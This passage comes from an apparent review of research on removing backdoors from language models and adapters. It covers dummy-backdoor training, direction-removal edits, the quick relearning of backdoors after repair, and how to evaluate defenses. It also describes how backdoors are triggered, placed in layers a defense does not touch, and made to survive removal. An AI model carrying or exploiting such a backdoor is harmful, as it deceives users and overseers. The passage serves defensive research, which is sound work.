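| Pruning half of the adapter's weights | 75% | 92% | 71% | 5.0–5.5 |
| Rounding weights to 4 bits | 83% | 88% | 69% | 4.8–5.1 |
| CROW, an earlier method | 76% | 91% | 77% | 4.9–5.3 |
| BEEAR, an earlier method | 8% | 59% | 16% | 1.6–4.7 |
| Dummy backdoor | 1% | 7% | 2% | 5.2–5.4 |

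BEEAR nearly removed the random-string backdoor, but the model's quality score fell to 1.6, so it was hardly worth keeping.

### Removing a trigger that nobody has found

The dummy backdoor in the last row is Iwahana and colleagues' own method, and it doesn't require knowing the attacker's trigger. The defender uses 200 examples to plant a second backdoor with a known trigger and the same goal as the attacker's, then trains the model on another 200 examples to refuse when the known trigger appears. This training also disabled the attacker's backdoor.

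To see why this might work, the researchers measured the average change each trigger made to the model's internal activity and compared these changes by cosine similarity. In the middle and later layers, the similarity was 0.8 to 1.0 for triggers of the same kind and 0.6 to 0.8 for several pairs of different kinds. Although the triggers look nothing alike, each has to switch the model from refusing to complying, and the model may do that in much the same way each time.

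The random-string backdoor was perhaps an easy case, because the dummy backdoor's trigger already set off the unknown backdoor 33% of the time before the researchers planted the dummy. That rate was only 9% for the writing-style backdoor and 5% for the sentence-structure backdoor, and the method still worked on both. Quality scores held steady on Llama but fell by 10% to 13% on Mistral, another open model.

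The main limit is that the defender has to guess the attacker's goal. A dummy backdoor that made the model insult users did not reliably remove one that made it comply with harmful requests. A company could plant several dummies with different goals, but this would cost more and might reduce the model's quality somewhat.

*Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes three more methods. The first trains several copies of the suspect model to respond to different triggers, looks for internal components that change in all of them, suppresses those components, and briefly fine-tunes the model. The second steers the backdoor into a separate block of the network during training, and the developer then switches that block off. In most tests, this cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 0% and 10%. The third, by Li and Kim, edits a suspect adapter to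 remove the directions that carry the backdoor's influence. It cut attack success rates from nearly 100% to below 10%.

*LoRA-Patch* (2026) also cleans adapters without knowing the trigger, by comparing them with the trusted base model. Five backdoored adapters disturbed the model's internal direction associated with refusing requests much more than a clean one did. A single clean adapter is weak evidence for this difference, because a clean adapter for another task might disturb that direction just as much.

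### Blocked or gone?

Fu and Gao tested whether edits like these remove a backdoor or only block the route to it. They backdoored adapters for small language models so that a trigger made the model output a malicious command. For each part of the adapter's output, they found the direction in which the trigger changed it most and removed the component in that direction. If that direction is the first of two coordinates, an output of (2, 1) becomes (0, 1).

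The edit took seconds and reduced attack success to zero in six of seven model configurations. In the seventh, the rate fell only from 17.5% to 16.2%. The edit worked even when the researchers calculated the direction from harmless phrases such as "thank you" instead of the trigger.

Next, they trained the repaired models and, for comparison, a clean model on five poisoned examples. The table shows the attack success rate for a model with 500 million parameters.

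| Starting point | Before | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean base model | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Attacker's adapter deleted | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| One direction removed | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Li and Kim's edit, two versions | 0% | 92–97% | 100% |
| New adapter, 1,000 clean examples | 0% | 0% | 42% |

The edited models relearned the backdoor in one pass, while the clean model needed two. During the first pass, the average training loss on the poisoned examples was 0.40 for the model with one direction removed and 2.27 for the clean model, so the edited model had much less to learn. *LoRA-Patch* also reduced the backdoor's success rate to zero, but the backdoor came back in one pass.

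Further tests suggest that the poisoned adapter's directions help the backdoor return. Adding random noise to the adapter did not slow the return, but scrambling its directions made it behave like the clean model. As Fu and Gao removed more directions, the remaining response to the trigger fell from 58% to 12% of its original size, and the success rate after one pass fell from 100% to zero.

The rebound shows that a backdoor can remain mostly intact even when the attack success rate is zero. It adds little danger in itself, because someone who can train a model on poisoned examples can backdoor a clean one with one extra pass. The comparison with a clean model is essential, since without it even the deleted adapter would look like a failed repair after two passes.

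Fu and Gao's final method replaces six directions with ones from a cleanly trained adapter. In their larger test, the success rate was 0% after one pass and 43% after two. But a defender who has a clean adapter for the same task could use that instead.

### Judging a claim of success

Evaluators should test a defense on triggers and targets that its designers did not anticipate. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test of Safe LoRA, which uses the differences between a base model and its safety-trained version to guide its edits. Those differences are mainly in the attention layers. The attacker had put the backdoor in other layers, and the defense had almost no effect.

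A defence should also be tested against adaptive attacks. An and colleagues tried adding a penalty to the attacker's loss. They also tried leaving the first denoising step clean, because their search examined only that step, but the backdoor then failed to work. In the work on masked diffusion models, researchers penalized any difference between the model's first predictions with and without the trigger, and attack success fell from 82% to 6%. Both results are encouraging, but the defenders designed the attacks themselves and had less reason to persist than a real attacker would. Iwahana and colleagues tested no adaptive attacks.

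The quality scores should cover safety as well as usefulness. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that deleting a backdoor's direction from a language model's weights also made the model worse at refusing harmful requests, because the two behaviors share directions. The paper proposes edits that protect refusals. When Fu and Gao applied a similar edit to their adapter, the trigger still worked in 28% to 34% of tests, though an adapter has far fewer directions to separate than a full model.

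A company that repairs every flagged model will retrain some clean ones because of false alarms, so it needs to know how much quality those models lose.

Some of Fu and Gao's tests used only 12 prompts, so a score of zero in those tests is consistent with a true rate of up to 22%. With the 99 prompts that Iwahana and colleagues used, the limit would be about 3%.

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can run the trigger search again after the repair, as An and colleagues did. The buyer can also plant backdoors in a copy of the model and check whether the repair removes them. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) describes a similar experiment with eight backdoors that change the language, sentiment, wording or capitalization of the output. The researchers remove one backdoor at a time and measure the effect on the other seven. This kind of test is informative only to the extent that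 the attacker's backdoor resembles the planted ones.
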